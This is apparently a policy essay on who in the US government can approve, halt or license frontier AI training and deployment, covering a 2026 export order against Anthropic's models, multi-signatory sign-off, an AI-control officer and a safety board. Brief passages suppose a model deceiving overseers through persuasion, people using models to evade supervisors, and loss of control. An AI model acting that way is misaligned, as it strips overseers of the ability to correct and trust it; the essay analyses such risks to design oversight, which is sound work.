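The administration went beyond threats at 5:21 p.m. on June 12, when Anthropic received an order to deny all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States and including those it employed, access to its Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 models. The two were the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a smaller group of users. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) announced that the company would disable both models for all customers to comply. The R Street Institute reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent the order and that Anthropic had switched off both models worldwide by midnight.

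The government was worried about a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) summarizes both sides' accounts. David Sacks, formerly Trump's AI adviser, said the jailbreak could make Fable 5 work as a cyberweapon and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the jailbreak had revealed only a few minor software flaws, which the government already knew about and other public models could also find.

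Leicht (2026), in *The Moonshot*, argues that the administration acted for domestic cybersecurity reasons and chose export controls because they were the strongest tool available at short notice. The letter's wording supports him. According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, Commerce cited a rule about military-intelligence uses in certain countries, including Russia and China, but applied the order to foreigners of every nationality. Commerce also cited a law that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security.

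The order was an "is informed" letter, in which Commerce privately notifies one company that it now needs a license for a certain kind of export. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) says Commerce has used these letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China, but calls the breadth of this one unprecedented.

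It is doubtful that the law allowed it. Export rules treat releasing controlled technology to a foreigner on American soil as an export to that person's home country. But Fable 5's users receive only its answers, never its weights or code, and Commerce has classified cloud computing as a service outside the rules. Commerce could respond that a rival can copy much of a model's ability by training another model on a huge number of its answers. The Harvard essay finds this argument unconvincing because the rules do not count releasing a finished program to a foreigner in the United States as an export, even though engineers can sometimes reconstruct its source code. Rozenshtein calls the legal authority plausible, but notes that in January the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, apparently because it thought the existing law did not go that far.

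Commerce later relaxed the order for Mythos 5. Tech Policy Press quotes a letter that exempted a list of approved organizations and Anthropic's own foreign employees. On June 30, Anthropic announced that Commerce had lifted the controls on both models. Access began to return on July 1, according to *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* (Stanciuc, 2026), so the public had gone without Fable 5 for nearly three weeks.

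The order stopped external deployment and also interfered with internal deployment, because it covered foreign employees. It did not prohibit any training run. A future order might hinder training indirectly. Rozenshtein considers a model's weights the clearest fit for export controls, and a control on weights could keep foreign researchers away from a model they were developing, including people the company needed to fix the problem that worried the government. The company could still continue with its American staff.

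While the license requirement was in force, Commerce could effectively decide whether a model was deployed, but it had published no standard for granting approval. Anthropic objected to this, although it agrees that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a fair process set out in law. Rozenshtein thinks only Congress can create a proper licensing system.

### The White House Accord and the Super Intelligence Force

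On September 29, Trump and executives from six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*, September 2026). Trump called the accord "morally binding" (Khaleej Times, *Trump names national intelligence chief*, 2026), but it is voluntary and has no legal force. The companies promised to police themselves, so they still decide whether to train or release a model.

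Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on October 4. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it, and it reports to the president and Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff. Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI* lists the other leaders, including Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, who attended Hegseth's February meeting with Amodei. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) also names Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as members.

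Clayton said the force had 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities and to recommend what role the federal government should play. If the 120 days began with the announcement, the report is due around the beginning of February 2027. Under its charter, as the Wall Street Journal described it, the force is also to review how the government learns about hacks and other AI incidents, and to propose ways to improve the government's response "under existing authorities". No published account of the charter describes a power to approve or stop a model. The force is an advisory body, though some of its members run agencies that have their own powers.

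The Justice Department announced a separate task force on November 5 to coordinate its investigations and lawsuits involving AI and to serve as its main contact with Clayton's group. National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) describes the task force's purpose as enforcement and support for American AI companies. Prosecutors can punish companies that break the law but have no power to approve training runs.

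### Which decisions these powers reach

The executive branch has the most influence over a scale-up while a company still needs chips or electricity, because a company that has both can start a training run without anyone's permission.

Officials would find it even harder to make an unwilling company begin a training run. They would have to argue that the company must supply a model that does not exist yet, and the company could cite the rule about items it does not supply. Commerce could override that rule, but it would have to defend the broadest reading of the Act in court. The government would have a better case against a company that already trains custom models for other customers, because training is a service that company performs. Even a favorable ruling might not produce a good model, because a court would struggle to tell whether the researchers had done their best.

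Officials also have no direct power to halt a run already under way. Commerce could try to reassign the data center, but it would first need the finding about scarcity, and a dangerous run might end before the legal work was complete.

Internal deployment is the largest gap in the executive branch's authority, because a company with a finished model and enough chips needs nothing more from the government, except an export license if Commerce has already placed controls on the model. An order like the one in June would bar only the company's foreign staff from the model.

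The government can act much faster against a release, since the June order took effect within hours. That power may not survive a serious challenge in court, but a company would have to take its model down in the meantime.

The president can already decide, within the law, how the military uses a model it has. Whether he can override the supplier's terms is unresolved, because Hegseth cut Anthropic off instead of testing the Act.

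## Joint approval by several project leaders

In *America's Superintelligence Project*, Harris and Harris propose that the most dangerous training runs should require the agreement of several leaders, so that no single person could start one. They give the idea only a few paragraphs. These decision rights would be new, because neither the Defense Production Act nor export controls give any official a recognized power to approve a run. A law, an executive order or a contract with the companies could create them.

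### A leader for each kind of risk

The project may have to decide whether to start a training run that it expects to produce major weapons capability and that may also make the model harder to control. Harris and Harris would "probably want" separate leaders for strategy, security and control of the AI to sign off on "major decisions like this". The strategy leader would presumably ask whether the country needs the capability and how rivals would respond. The security leader would ask whether spies could steal the model or sabotage the run, and the control leader whether the model would do what its operators intended.

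Dividing this authority makes sense because a director who is afraid of losing to China can easily dismiss an ambiguous technical warning. If the control leader must separately approve the decision, the director has to persuade someone whose job is to take that warning seriously.

But the requirement only applies if someone forecasts major weapons capability. If the forecasters expect a modest improvement, the run needs only an ordinary manager's approval, so the forecasters could in practice decide which runs get joint review. Adding triggers that are harder to dispute would be safer. Hastings-Woodhouse wants technical teams to report to project leaders at regular intervals (such as every quarter), after each set increase in effective compute, and whenever a model shows an ability on a predefined list. She would also require reports well before a risk became unacceptable. The same events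 could trigger the three-leader review.

Harris and Harris do not name the offices that would hold the three signatures. They asked officials from dozens of departments and agencies who should own the project, and concluded that if one department oversees it, that will probably have to be the Department of Energy, which has experience with supercomputers, large infrastructure and nuclear security. But most of the specialists they consulted, including some in government, doubted that the government could run such a project well day to day. Harris and Harris therefore expect a partnership with the AI companies, in which the government supervises at a high level and closely monitors security, control and the integrity of the chain of command.

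That division suggests that government officials would sign for security and control, although monitoring a project doesn't necessarily give them the right to refuse a training run. Harris and Harris also want the government to pay directly for security, control and oversight, because investors have little reason to. Since investors would share the profits from any model the project could safely sell, a company employee who signed for control would be under pressure to approve. If the founding documents did not name the signatories, the energy secretary would probably choose them, and company executives would decide whatever the contract did not reserve for the signatories.

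### The officer for AI control

A former senior intelligence executive suggested to Harris and Harris that the project have a kind of ombudsman for AI control. This officer would review the risks whenever the project planned to make a model more capable or loosen its containment. Harris and Harris want at least one person with deep technical expertise to do this job full time, report directly to project leadership, and have "some amount of authority" over development and deployment across the project.

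Harris and Harris want the officer to report directly to the leaders because the early signs that people are losing control of a model could be ambiguous and easy to dismiss. The officer could tell the leaders when a manager had patched a problem without fixing its cause. Harris and Harris add that the leaders need enough technical knowledge to recognize when someone is reasoning toward a preferred answer.

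"Some amount of authority" over deployments is vague. An ombudsman usually investigates complaints and recommends remedies, which would make this officer an adviser. But the phrase could also mean a veto, for instance over connecting a model to the internet for a cyber operation.

It is also unclear whether the ombudsman is the leader who signs for control. If so, one of the three signatories reports to project leadership while the other two may belong to it, which would make it hard for the ombudsman to refuse them. If different people hold the two roles, the ombudsman could handle everyday containment questions while the control leader signed for the largest runs. Separate roles seem better, provided the ombudsman can reach all three signatories. This arrangement would also cover internal deployment, which the sign-off proposal does not explicitly mention.

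### What operators could decide alone

Harris and Harris expect that cyber operators and national security leaders will have to make some decisions too quickly for joint approval, while leaving few traces for foreign intelligence services to notice. The project would define those decisions narrowly and refer others to someone with "greater democratic accountability". They consider this split an obvious place to start, but leave the project's designers to decide which decisions belong in each group.

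The decision to start a large training run should go up the chain of command, because it is never urgent enough to delegate. Delegated decisions would mostly concern the use of finished models. For example, a standing order might let a duty officer use a model to cut an intruder off from the project's own network, but require the president's approval before the same model is used to disable a foreign power station.

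Harris and Harris model this split in authority on nuclear command. They write that the nuclear chain of command does not always begin with the president, because base commanders or similar personnel have authority to launch in some contexts, subject to additional checks. They describe this as current practice, but the only source they link to is *The Doomsday Machine*, a memoir by Daniel Ellsberg, who worked on nuclear war planning around 1960, when the claim was true.

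*All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle, 2025), a study for the Federation of American Scientists, describes how presidents first granted authority to use nuclear weapons and then took it back. In April 1956, Dwight Eisenhower gave air defense forces permission to use nuclear weapons against bombers attacking American territory. The country had almost no early warning and no efficient way to send the president's orders to those forces. In late 1959, he approved broader instructions for top commanders, according to the National Security Archive's *First Documented Evidence That U.S. Presidents Predelegated Nuclear Weapons Release Authority* (1998). They could respond to a major attack if there was no time, or no way, to reach higher authorities, for example if the Soviet Union launched missiles at the United States and nobody could contact the president.

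In January 1961, national security adviser McGeorge Bundy warned John F. Kennedy that a subordinate commander facing a substantial Russian attack could start a nuclear war on his own initiative. Kennedy left the instructions that allowed this in place. Other standing orders called for an automatic "full nuclear response" against both the Soviet Union and China if the president died or disappeared during an attack. Lyndon Johnson changed those orders in October 1968, after every adviser at a meeting with him recommended it. The last formal delegation, to the commander of North American air defense, appears to have ended in 1992. General Robert Kehler, a former head of Strategic Command, told Knight-Boyle that officials had gradually recognized that "the risks outweighed the benefits".

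The public record suggests that the United States tried this kind of delegation and largely gave it up. However, the Los Angeles Times' *Ike Delegated Approval for Nuclear Strike, Files Show* cited unnamed sources in 1998 who said that some elements of the practice still existed. The details remain largely secret, and Harris and Harris may have heard something from their interviewees that the public has not.

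This history shows how hard it is to keep delegation narrow, though it doesn't rule out delegation in an AI project. Eisenhower's conditions depended on whether there was time to call, and the commander who wanted to act made that judgment. An AI operator would be in the same position. Presidents could withdraw the authority partly because communications and early warning improved, so a project with fast, secure links to its leaders would need to delegate less. Hastings-Woodhouse describes a precedent in CRITIC, a government system for urgent intelligence. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time critical reports took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one.

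In an interview for The Cognitive Revolution's *Securing Superintelligence*, Edouard Harris said that AI has more in common with biological weapons than with nuclear weapons, because biological weapons are hard to control and pathogens have escaped from laboratories. If he is right, the project needs joint approval before creating a dangerous model as well as before using one.

### How many signatures

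Harris and Harris ask how many people should have to sign off independently on a major decision but do not propose a number. Requiring more signatures makes an unsafe training run less likely to start, but it also makes a safe one more likely to be blocked.

As a hypothetical example, suppose each of three signatories wrongly approves 20 percent of unsafe runs and wrongly refuses 20 percent of safe runs. Suppose also that their mistakes are independent, so one signatory's error on a run doesn't change the chance that the others err on it. All three would then approve 0.8 percent of unsafe runs (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2). They would all approve 51.2 percent of safe runs (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8) and block the other 48.8 percent.

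| Signatures required | Unsafe runs approved | Safe runs blocked |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 4% | 36% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 48.8% |
| 5 | 0.03% | 67.2% |

Requiring a third signature therefore prevents 3.2 unsafe approvals in every 100 unsafe runs, but blocks another 12.8 of every 100 safe ones. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how many proposed runs are unsafe and how bad the results would be. Even five signatures might be worthwhile if an unsafe run could kill millions of people, while one or two would be enough if the worst outcome is a wasted month of computing.

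The project could resubmit a blocked run later, so refusing a safe run may only delay it. But the project could also resubmit unsafe runs. If the signatories' mistakes were independent from one submission to the next, an unsafe run submitted five times would have a 3.9 percent chance of approval, almost five times the chance for a single submission. The project would need a rule against resubmitting a run without new evidence.

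The multiplication also assumes that all three people look for the same danger, whereas Harris and Harris want each to represent a different one. If a run is well guarded and strategically sound but would produce a model that nobody can control, the strategy and security leaders have no reason within their own subjects to refuse it. If each still wrongly refuses 20 percent of the runs that are fine on their own subject, the chance of approval is 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 12.8 percent, which is sixteen times the 0.8 percent in the first calculation. The project would still block nearly half of its safe runs. It could require a second expert on control to sign as well, or require each leader to judge the whole case, with the specialist's view as evidence.

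Some proposals for authorizing nuclear launches also require more than one official to agree. Richard Betts and Matthew Waxman, two national security scholars, propose that, except during an enemy attack, the secretary of defense certify that the president's order is valid and the attorney general certify that it is legal. Knight-Boyle objects that officials could disagree about whether an attack had begun. She also thinks general schemes for a second signature fail in practice, because a presidential appointee is unlikely to restrain the president, and because the country might be unable to respond if the second person were dead, could not be reached, or disagreed.

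Her worry about deadlock matters less for training. If two leaders approve a run and the third does not, the computers can do other work while the leaders argue. Deputies could sign for leaders who are ill or traveling. But her point about appointees still applies fully. Three people who owe their jobs to the same president may all approve a run because they know he wants it.

### Shared briefings and direct access to researchers

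Leaders who decide separately may still make the same mistake if they rely on the same document. Suppose the project's managers write one briefing for all three signatories. For 10 percent of unsafe runs, the briefing omits a crucial warning and all three leaders approve. For the other 90 percent, each leader errs independently about 11 percent of the time. Each leader still wrongly approves 20 percent of unsafe runs overall, but all three now approve about 10.1 percent of them instead of 0.8 percent. If every mistake came from the briefing, all three would approve 20 percent, and requiring the second and third signatures would not prevent any unsafe runs.

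A shared briefing might make the process look better. If half of the leaders' mistakes about safe runs also came from the briefing, they would block about 37 percent of those runs instead of 48.8 percent. The project would move faster and its leaders would disagree less, but nobody would notice the unsafe approvals until something went wrong.

This is a strong reason for one of the most practical demands in Harris and Harris's report, that the oversight team talk to technical researchers "directly and constantly" instead of getting all its information through project leadership. Some AI companies, they write, use their policy teams to filter what the government hears. Dozens of people in government and at the companies privately complained to them about this. Officials knew they were getting an incomplete picture, and researchers wanted to share concerns but their employers would not let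 them. Most of these people are anonymous, but Harris and Harris have unusually broad contacts. According to GZERO Media's *Avoiding extinction*, their firm interviewed more than 200 people for an earlier report that the State Department commissioned in 2022.

Researchers also disagree with each other. Harris and Harris discussed the chance of losing control of a superintelligence with 12 current or former researchers at frontier companies. Typical estimates ranged from 10 to 80 percent. A briefing that gave only the middle of that range would hide their disagreement. A control leader who talked to several of these researchers could ask what evidence would change their minds and whether the project could collect it before the run.

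Researchers would need protection to speak freely. Harris and Harris want whistleblower protections for those whose assessments differ from their managers' stated views, and a duty to report problems. Hastings-Woodhouse would add a formal dissent channel that must resolve disputes rather than just record them. A surrogate could argue a researcher's case to keep the researcher anonymous. She also suggests legal protection for people who reasonably believe a disclosure would make a catastrophe less likely, because the current standard of a "substantial and specific danger" may be too hard to meet.

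Hastings-Woodhouse notes that under the 1979 rules for CRITIC, a fast reporting system, any government official could write an urgent message, but only the National Security Agency could transmit it to its final recipients. An AI project that copied this rule could recreate the filter that Harris and Harris want to remove.

Direct access to researchers would not make the signatories fully independent. If every researcher relied on the same flawed test, three separate conversations would produce the same wrong answer. It would help if each signatory chose which researchers to meet, and if at least one signatory could order a new test from people outside the team that built the model.

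### Authenticating orders and removing leaders

The project would also need to verify that an order to a model came from someone authorized to give it. A nuclear launch order involves few choices, roughly where to aim and whether to fire. IFLScience describes how two weapons operators verify the codes and turn their keys at the same time, so neither can launch alone. The codes have not always been kept safe. Knight-Boyle recounts that Bill Clinton reportedly lost his for months, and that the FBI recovered Ronald Reagan's from a hospital trash can after the 1981 attempt on his life.

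Codes and keys would solve less of the problem for AI. Harris and Harris point out that people instruct a model with prompts, which can contain almost any request. A code can show that an authorized officer sent the prompt "disable the enemy's air defenses", but not which hospitals might lose power if the model does so by attacking the electrical grid. Somebody would also have to approve the content, including the tools the model may use and the targets it must avoid. Operators may also send hundreds of follow-up prompts during one operation. Requiring several signatures for each would be impractical, so the leaders would have to approve a plan with limits and rely on operators to stay within them.

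Harris and Harris suggest keeping a digital chain of custody, a record of who handled what, and barring anyone from using a model alone once its persuasiveness passes a set level. Testers could check for this by having the project's own models try to convince certain staff members of a false but strategically important claim. The signatories should probably be among the people tested. If all three asked the same persuasive model to summarize the evidence for a training run, they would again share a briefing, written by a system like the one they were supposed to judge.

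Harris and Harris also leave open how to remove a leader who is under duress, under foreign influence or otherwise compromised. They want a removal process that is hard to compromise, and they ask who should test the leaders and their communication channels. If the project's security staff did this testing, the security leader's subordinates could investigate the other two signatories, and a control leader who kept refusing to approve runs might come under suspicion.

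If the president or energy secretary could dismiss a signatory at will, they could get around a refusal by appointing a replacement who would approve the run. But a compromised leader whom nobody could dismiss could block the project indefinitely. A reasonable rule would let a superior suspend a signatory immediately, require a separate body to confirm the removal, and bar the temporary replacement from approving any run the suspended leader had refused. Harris and Harris say the project must ultimately answer to elected representatives, so the confirming body might include some of them. This rule would raise the constitutional question of whether Congress could limit the president's power to dismiss such officials.

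### Speed, secrecy and early checks

Harris and Harris insist that checks must exist before the project needs them, but they accept that checks take time to develop and slow the project down. Leaders must also keep information about major decisions within a small group to prevent leaks.

Designing the checks should add little delay if the project starts soon enough, since lawyers could write the approval rules while builders work on the data center. Delays to individual runs are harder to avoid. Harris and Harris want sign-off to be "balanced and fast" but set no deadline and don't say what should happen if a leader does not answer. The leaders could meet quickly, but the tests they ask for might take months. In the interview with The Cognitive Revolution, Jeremie Harris described the wider problem as overconstrained, because superintelligence may be very hard to control and a deal with China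 to slow down is out of reach for now. On that view, refusing a run also carries a serious risk, since China may use the time to catch up.

That argument supports quick review, but not leaving out the control leader. Harris and Harris themselves think that if the project nears superintelligence without reliable means of control, pushing ahead could create more problems than it solves. They value a lead over China partly because it would give the project time to develop those means. If the project never used its lead to wait, it would lose much of that benefit.

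Secrecy is less of an obstacle to requiring several signatures. Three signatories, each with a deputy, add at most six people to a project that will employ far more. Researchers already know about their own work, so a signatory can question them without telling them much. Secrecy conflicts more with democratic accountability, because voters can't judge a decision they never hear about. But the government could publish the approval rules and name the offices that must sign without revealing any particular training run. Harris and Harris think a public commitment to credible oversight would also win foreign support for the United States. They give no evidence for this, though there would be little downside to trying it.

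Their best argument for acting early is that it may be too late to add checks later. As AI agents take over research, a few people, or even one, could end up controlling a company's most advanced work. Anyone with a powerful model might also use it to deceive or get around their supervisors. New checks would then need the cooperation of the people they were meant to restrain.

More ordinary habits can also cause trouble. According to *Atria Dawn* (2026), a paper on the AI system of that name, many of the system's developers gave AI agents broad permission to act so that long runs would not stall while waiting for approval. They set the limits of the agents' authority for convenience, without deliberately deciding what those limits should be. A project racing China would face much stronger pressure to do the same.

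The nuclear record partly supports Harris and Harris. Commanders kept some form of advance launch authority for more than three decades after 1956, even though Bundy had warned about it within five years. But presidents eventually took it back, so early mistakes were not permanent. Harris and Harris would answer that those commanders had no machine that could help them keep their power. Nobody knows whether an AI system could do that, but the possibility is a good reason to decide before the first large training run who must sign and who can remove the signers. The project can set other rules later, such as the exact capability level that counts as "major", because it will learn more about its models as it trains them.

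## A board with power to approve each stage

Hastings-Woodhouse wants Congress to create a civilian board of technical experts with statutory power to approve or refuse each major step in a model's development. Project leaders would still run the work day to day, but they could not start a large training run or deploy a finished model until the board voted in favor.

### From safety case to vote

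Hastings-Woodhouse proposes that at each checkpoint, engineers bring the board an affirmative safety case showing that the risk falls below an acceptable level. Failing to find a danger would not be enough. If the engineers could not show that the risk was acceptable, the project could not move to the next stage, even if the only obstacle was that the science was too immature to tell.

She borrows this standard from other dangerous industries. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses American power reactors, expects designers to show that a large core meltdown would happen less than once in 10,000 years. The board would set similar limits for AI, which could differ by type of risk. It might tolerate less risk of permanently losing control of a model than of power becoming too concentrated. Engineers could in principle meet a limit by showing that they thoroughly understand the model's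 internal workings, or by a mathematical proof. They would also need an emergency plan for dangers that appear after internal deployment, just as a nuclear plant needs emergency plans before it can get an operating license.

The board would receive a second document from a risk monitoring team, whose only job is to estimate risk. At each checkpoint, this team would estimate the probability of each serious outcome that could follow from moving to the next stage, such as loss of control, and the overall probability of catastrophe. It would also forecast the risk several stages ahead.

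Hastings-Woodhouse separates the team that estimates risk from the people who manage it, drawing on a 1983 National Research Council report that dealt mainly with hazardous chemicals. Estimating a risk is descriptive, but deciding how much risk to accept involves value judgments, which can distort the estimate. The report stopped short of recommending separate staffs, since they might communicate badly. She thinks the stakes of AGI justify them anyway and suggests weekly meetings to keep the teams in touch. An internal audit team would check whether the project follows its own safety rules and look for weaknesses in its methods.

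This arrangement partly solves the problem of the shared briefing, because the risk team may include a warning that the engineers leave out. But both teams could rely on the same flawed test, and Hastings-Woodhouse would even let the risk team use the project's own models for forecasting if the board agreed. Her better safeguard is to give board members the same access to data centers, information and staff as on-site contractors, so they can check for themselves.

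The risk team's numbers would be rough. Hastings-Woodhouse admits that there is no established method for forecasting AI catastrophes and that both AI experts and professional forecasters disagree widely about them. She expects estimates for the next stage to be better than long-range ones. A board that receives an estimate of 2 percent should still ask how far apart the individual forecasts were.

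The board then votes, and a supermajority must approve. The first vote comes before pre-training, when members have a plan and evidence from earlier and smaller models. The second comes after pre-training, when they can examine the raw model before engineers refine it. The third comes before internal deployment, and the board can approve some uses and refuse others. For example, it can allow safety research but not work on more capable models. After that, each grant of access to new systems, data or computing power needs another vote.

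A model that needed 20 extra permissions would therefore require 23 votes. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests simple majorities for low-risk, easily reversed decisions, but her examples are new evaluation techniques and changes to reporting rules, not permissions. A board could save time by approving a class of similar permissions at once. It could also ignore the many small training runs engineers use to tune settings or find bugs, since she wants it to focus on the project's largest model.

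She would also require the board to approve the project's plan for automating its research. Safety teams would write the plan, which would set firm limits on how much authority people may hand over to AI researchers and how much these AIs may speed up the work.

### Gaps in the proposed powers

Hastings-Woodhouse describes the board's powers in two places, and the descriptions do not quite match. Her list of checkpoints covers internal deployment for research "or other purposes", but her account of the board's main authorities covers only training a large model at a new level of computation and using an internal model for research applications specified in advance. If Congress adopted the narrower version, the board would have no vote after pre-training, and perhaps none when an intelligence agency wanted to use the model for analysis.

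Neither version has a rule for public release. The board could order a halt to a deployment, but nobody would need its approval to begin one, so the decision would fall by default to the project's leaders or the president. Approval for internal use is a poor substitute because it rests on evidence about screened staff working on guarded machines. A model that is safe with those staff might still help a member of the public make a biological weapon. OpenAI, a private developer, already requires a model to pass one safety review before employees use it for practical work and another before it reaches customers, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026).

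Hastings-Woodhouse also gives no deadline for a vote, so the board could block a run by never voting. Congress could require an answer within, say, 30 days of receiving a complete safety case. But it should not treat silence as consent, because the engineers could then proceed without persuading the board.

### How often engineers would report

Between votes, the board would learn about a model mainly from the technical teams' reports, which would also go to executive branch officials and to the audit and risk teams. Some reports would be quarterly, and others would be tied to effective compute. For the second kind, Hastings-Woodhouse cites the three intervals she found in company policies but does not choose one.

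The choice of reporting interval matters most when growth is fast. Suppose a project's effective compute rises a hundredfold. A team that reports at every doubling would send six reports, at 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 times the starting level. Reporting at every fourfold rise would reduce that to three, at 4, 16 and 64 times. Reporting at every sixfold rise would leave only two, at 6 and 36 times, and effective compute would then almost triple without another report.

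If the hundredfold rise took two years, quarterly reports alone would give the board eight chances to notice a problem, more than any of the three intervals. But if better algorithms cut that time to three months, the board would receive only one quarterly report, compared with six under the doubling rule. A project that expects AI to accelerate its research therefore needs an interval based on compute.

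The companies' own rules have changed since they adopted these intervals. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect on July 8, requires a Risk Report every three to six months. Anthropic must also publish an analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already assessed, and within 30 days of finding that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds. These deadlines depend on the date and on the model's abilities and risks, not on a set amount of compute. Over the two-year rise, Anthropic would have to produce four to eight scheduled reports. Some would cover decisions it had already made, since it may deploy a model internally between reports and review the decision afterward, whereas Hastings-Woodhouse's board would have to vote first.

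OpenAI bases its main requirements on what a model can do. The April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework* bars the company from deploying a model with "High" capability in a dangerous field until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. If a model reaches the more serious "Critical" level, the company also needs safeguards during development, whether or not it plans a release. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the framework because its models were approaching or reaching the critical thresholds, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

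OpenAI has since moved closer to Hastings-Woodhouse's checkpoints. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which OpenAI published that September, argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its actions. By November OpenAI required a safety review between stages, but it conducts these reviews itself, which is the large remaining difference from Hastings-Woodhouse's checkpoints.

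### Seats and votes

Hastings-Woodhouse does not say how many members the board should have or what fraction counts as a supermajority. The two nuclear agencies she uses as models each have five seats, so Congress might well choose five. It would also have to decide whether the fraction applies to all seats or only to the members in office.

With all five seats filled, "four of five seats" and "two-thirds of those sitting" both require four votes, because two-thirds of five is three and a third. With two seats vacant, only three people could vote, so the first rule could not be met and the project could not lawfully pass any checkpoint until the president and Senate filled a seat. Under the second rule, two votes would be enough.

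Vacancies on this scale have occurred at the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, one of the two models. In March 2024 it had only two of its five members and no quorum (Barber 2024, *Down to two members, DNFSB still seeking quorum*).

The more flexible rule keeps the project moving but weakens the check. Suppose, as in the earlier example of joint signatures, that each member independently has a 20 percent chance of approving an unsafe run.

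| Members in office | Votes needed: four of five seats | Votes needed: two-thirds of those sitting | Unsafe runs approved under the two-thirds rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 | 4 | 0.7% |
| 4 | 4 | 3 | 2.7% |
| 3 | Impossible | 2 | 10.4% |
| 2 | Impossible | 2 | 4% |

With two vacancies, the board would be about fifteen times as likely to approve an unsafe run. A president who wanted faster approvals could therefore delay nominations. Congress could remove much of this temptation by requiring at least three votes for approval, regardless of vacancies. A board with only three members would then have to be unanimous, and would approve 0.8 percent of unsafe runs.

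A full board blocks fewer safe runs than the unanimous sign-off that Harris and Harris propose, because one mistaken member cannot stop a run alone. If members also wrongly refuse 20 percent of safe runs, a four-of-five vote blocks about 26 percent of them, while three leaders who must all agree block 48.8 percent. The two arrangements let through nearly the same share of unsafe runs.

Repeated checkpoints reduce that advantage. If a safe model had a 74 percent chance of approval at each of four votes, and the mistakes at each stage were unrelated, it would pass all four at the first attempt only about 30 percent of the time. The true figure would probably be higher, because in practice the same people would judge related evidence at each stage. Still, a project with this design should expect delays even when its models are safe.

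### The two nuclear agencies

Most of the design for the board's membership comes from the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board. The U.S. Code makes that body an independent establishment within the executive branch, with five civilian members whom the president appoints and the Senate confirms. Members must be "respected experts in the field of nuclear safety", and no more than three may belong to the same political party. Hastings-Woodhouse adds that the National Academy of Sciences keeps a list of qualified people to help the president choose.

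Expertise on the risks of AGI is harder to identify. A distinguished publication record in machine learning may not be enough. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a survey of 111 AI experts in which most had not heard of basic concepts in catastrophic risk. She would judge candidates on their understanding of loss of control and severe misuse. She suggests looking for them in the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, in independent research groups such as METR and Redwood Research, and among people who test defense technology.

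In the same survey, familiarity with the concepts strongly predicted a higher estimate of the risk, so a board of people who know the subject would probably be more worried than AI researchers in general. Supporters would say that learning about the subject makes people more worried, while opponents would say that the choice of members had decided the votes in advance. Limiting the number of members from one party would not help much, because Democrats and Republicans can hold the same view of AI risk. A president could also satisfy that limit by appointing five experts who all thought the danger was slight.

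Hastings-Woodhouse's proposed board would have far more power than the Safety Board, whose recommendations the Energy Department must answer but may reject. The Safety Board's members must also consider whether a recommendation is technically and economically feasible, according to the Center for Presidential Transition's *Federal Position Descriptions*. The proposed board would set limits on risk and could stop the project at a checkpoint, and no official could reject its decisions. It would also be much more powerful than the wartime Interim Committee, which only advised.

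In one way, though, this board might be less independent than the Safety Board. Hastings-Woodhouse counts the board as part of the project's leadership, along with executive branch officials, whereas the Safety Board is outside the department it oversees. Members who share responsibility for the project's success may find it harder to refuse to approve the next stage.

Her example of a board with binding power is the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Its five commissioners make binding rules on reactor and materials safety and have the final word within the agency on disputes and appeals. They leave most of the work to nearly 3,000 employees, who oversee the country's 54 nuclear power plants, and subordinate boards usually handle individual licenses. An AGI project would be much more centralized, so she thinks its board could decide the main questions itself. But she describes no comparable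 staff for the board, so its members would depend heavily on the project's own risk and audit teams. Five people might struggle to examine a long safety case without their own analysts.

The proposed board would have the power to refuse the government's own project, possibly one that the president had called vital to national security. Neither nuclear agency offers a close precedent. The Commission can refuse licenses, but it mostly regulates private power companies, which have to accept a refusal. The Safety Board oversees a government program but has no power to refuse approval.

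### Technical safety and strategy

Hastings-Woodhouse would limit the board's jurisdiction to technical safety as far as possible. Members would decide whether the project can safely train a model or deploy it for research, while the executive branch would decide what to do with its capabilities and how to deal with foreign governments. If the board ordered a halt, for example, it would have no say over negotiations with China afterward. She proposes this limit partly to keep a small, unelected group from gaining too much power.

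Hastings-Woodhouse admits that there is no "bright line" between the two, and Aschenbrenner's scenario, in which safety measurements are ambiguous and China has stolen model weights, shows why. Under her rules the answer is fairly clear. The board refuses to approve the next run because the engineers cannot show that it is safe, and it leaves China's progress for others to consider. But the members would know about the theft, and someone who would otherwise have refused might decide that the ambiguous measurements were good enough.

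The limit on acceptable risk is not a purely technical matter either. An engineer can estimate that a run has a 1 percent chance of ending in loss of control, but no measurement can establish whether that is too much, because the answer depends on what the country would gain from the run and what it would risk by waiting. Hastings-Woodhouse separates the risk team from the decision-makers because managing risk involves value judgments, and she gives some of those judgments to the board. It would help to require the board to set its limits before it sees any particular run and to explain any later change in writing, so that members who bent a limit under pressure would have to do so openly.

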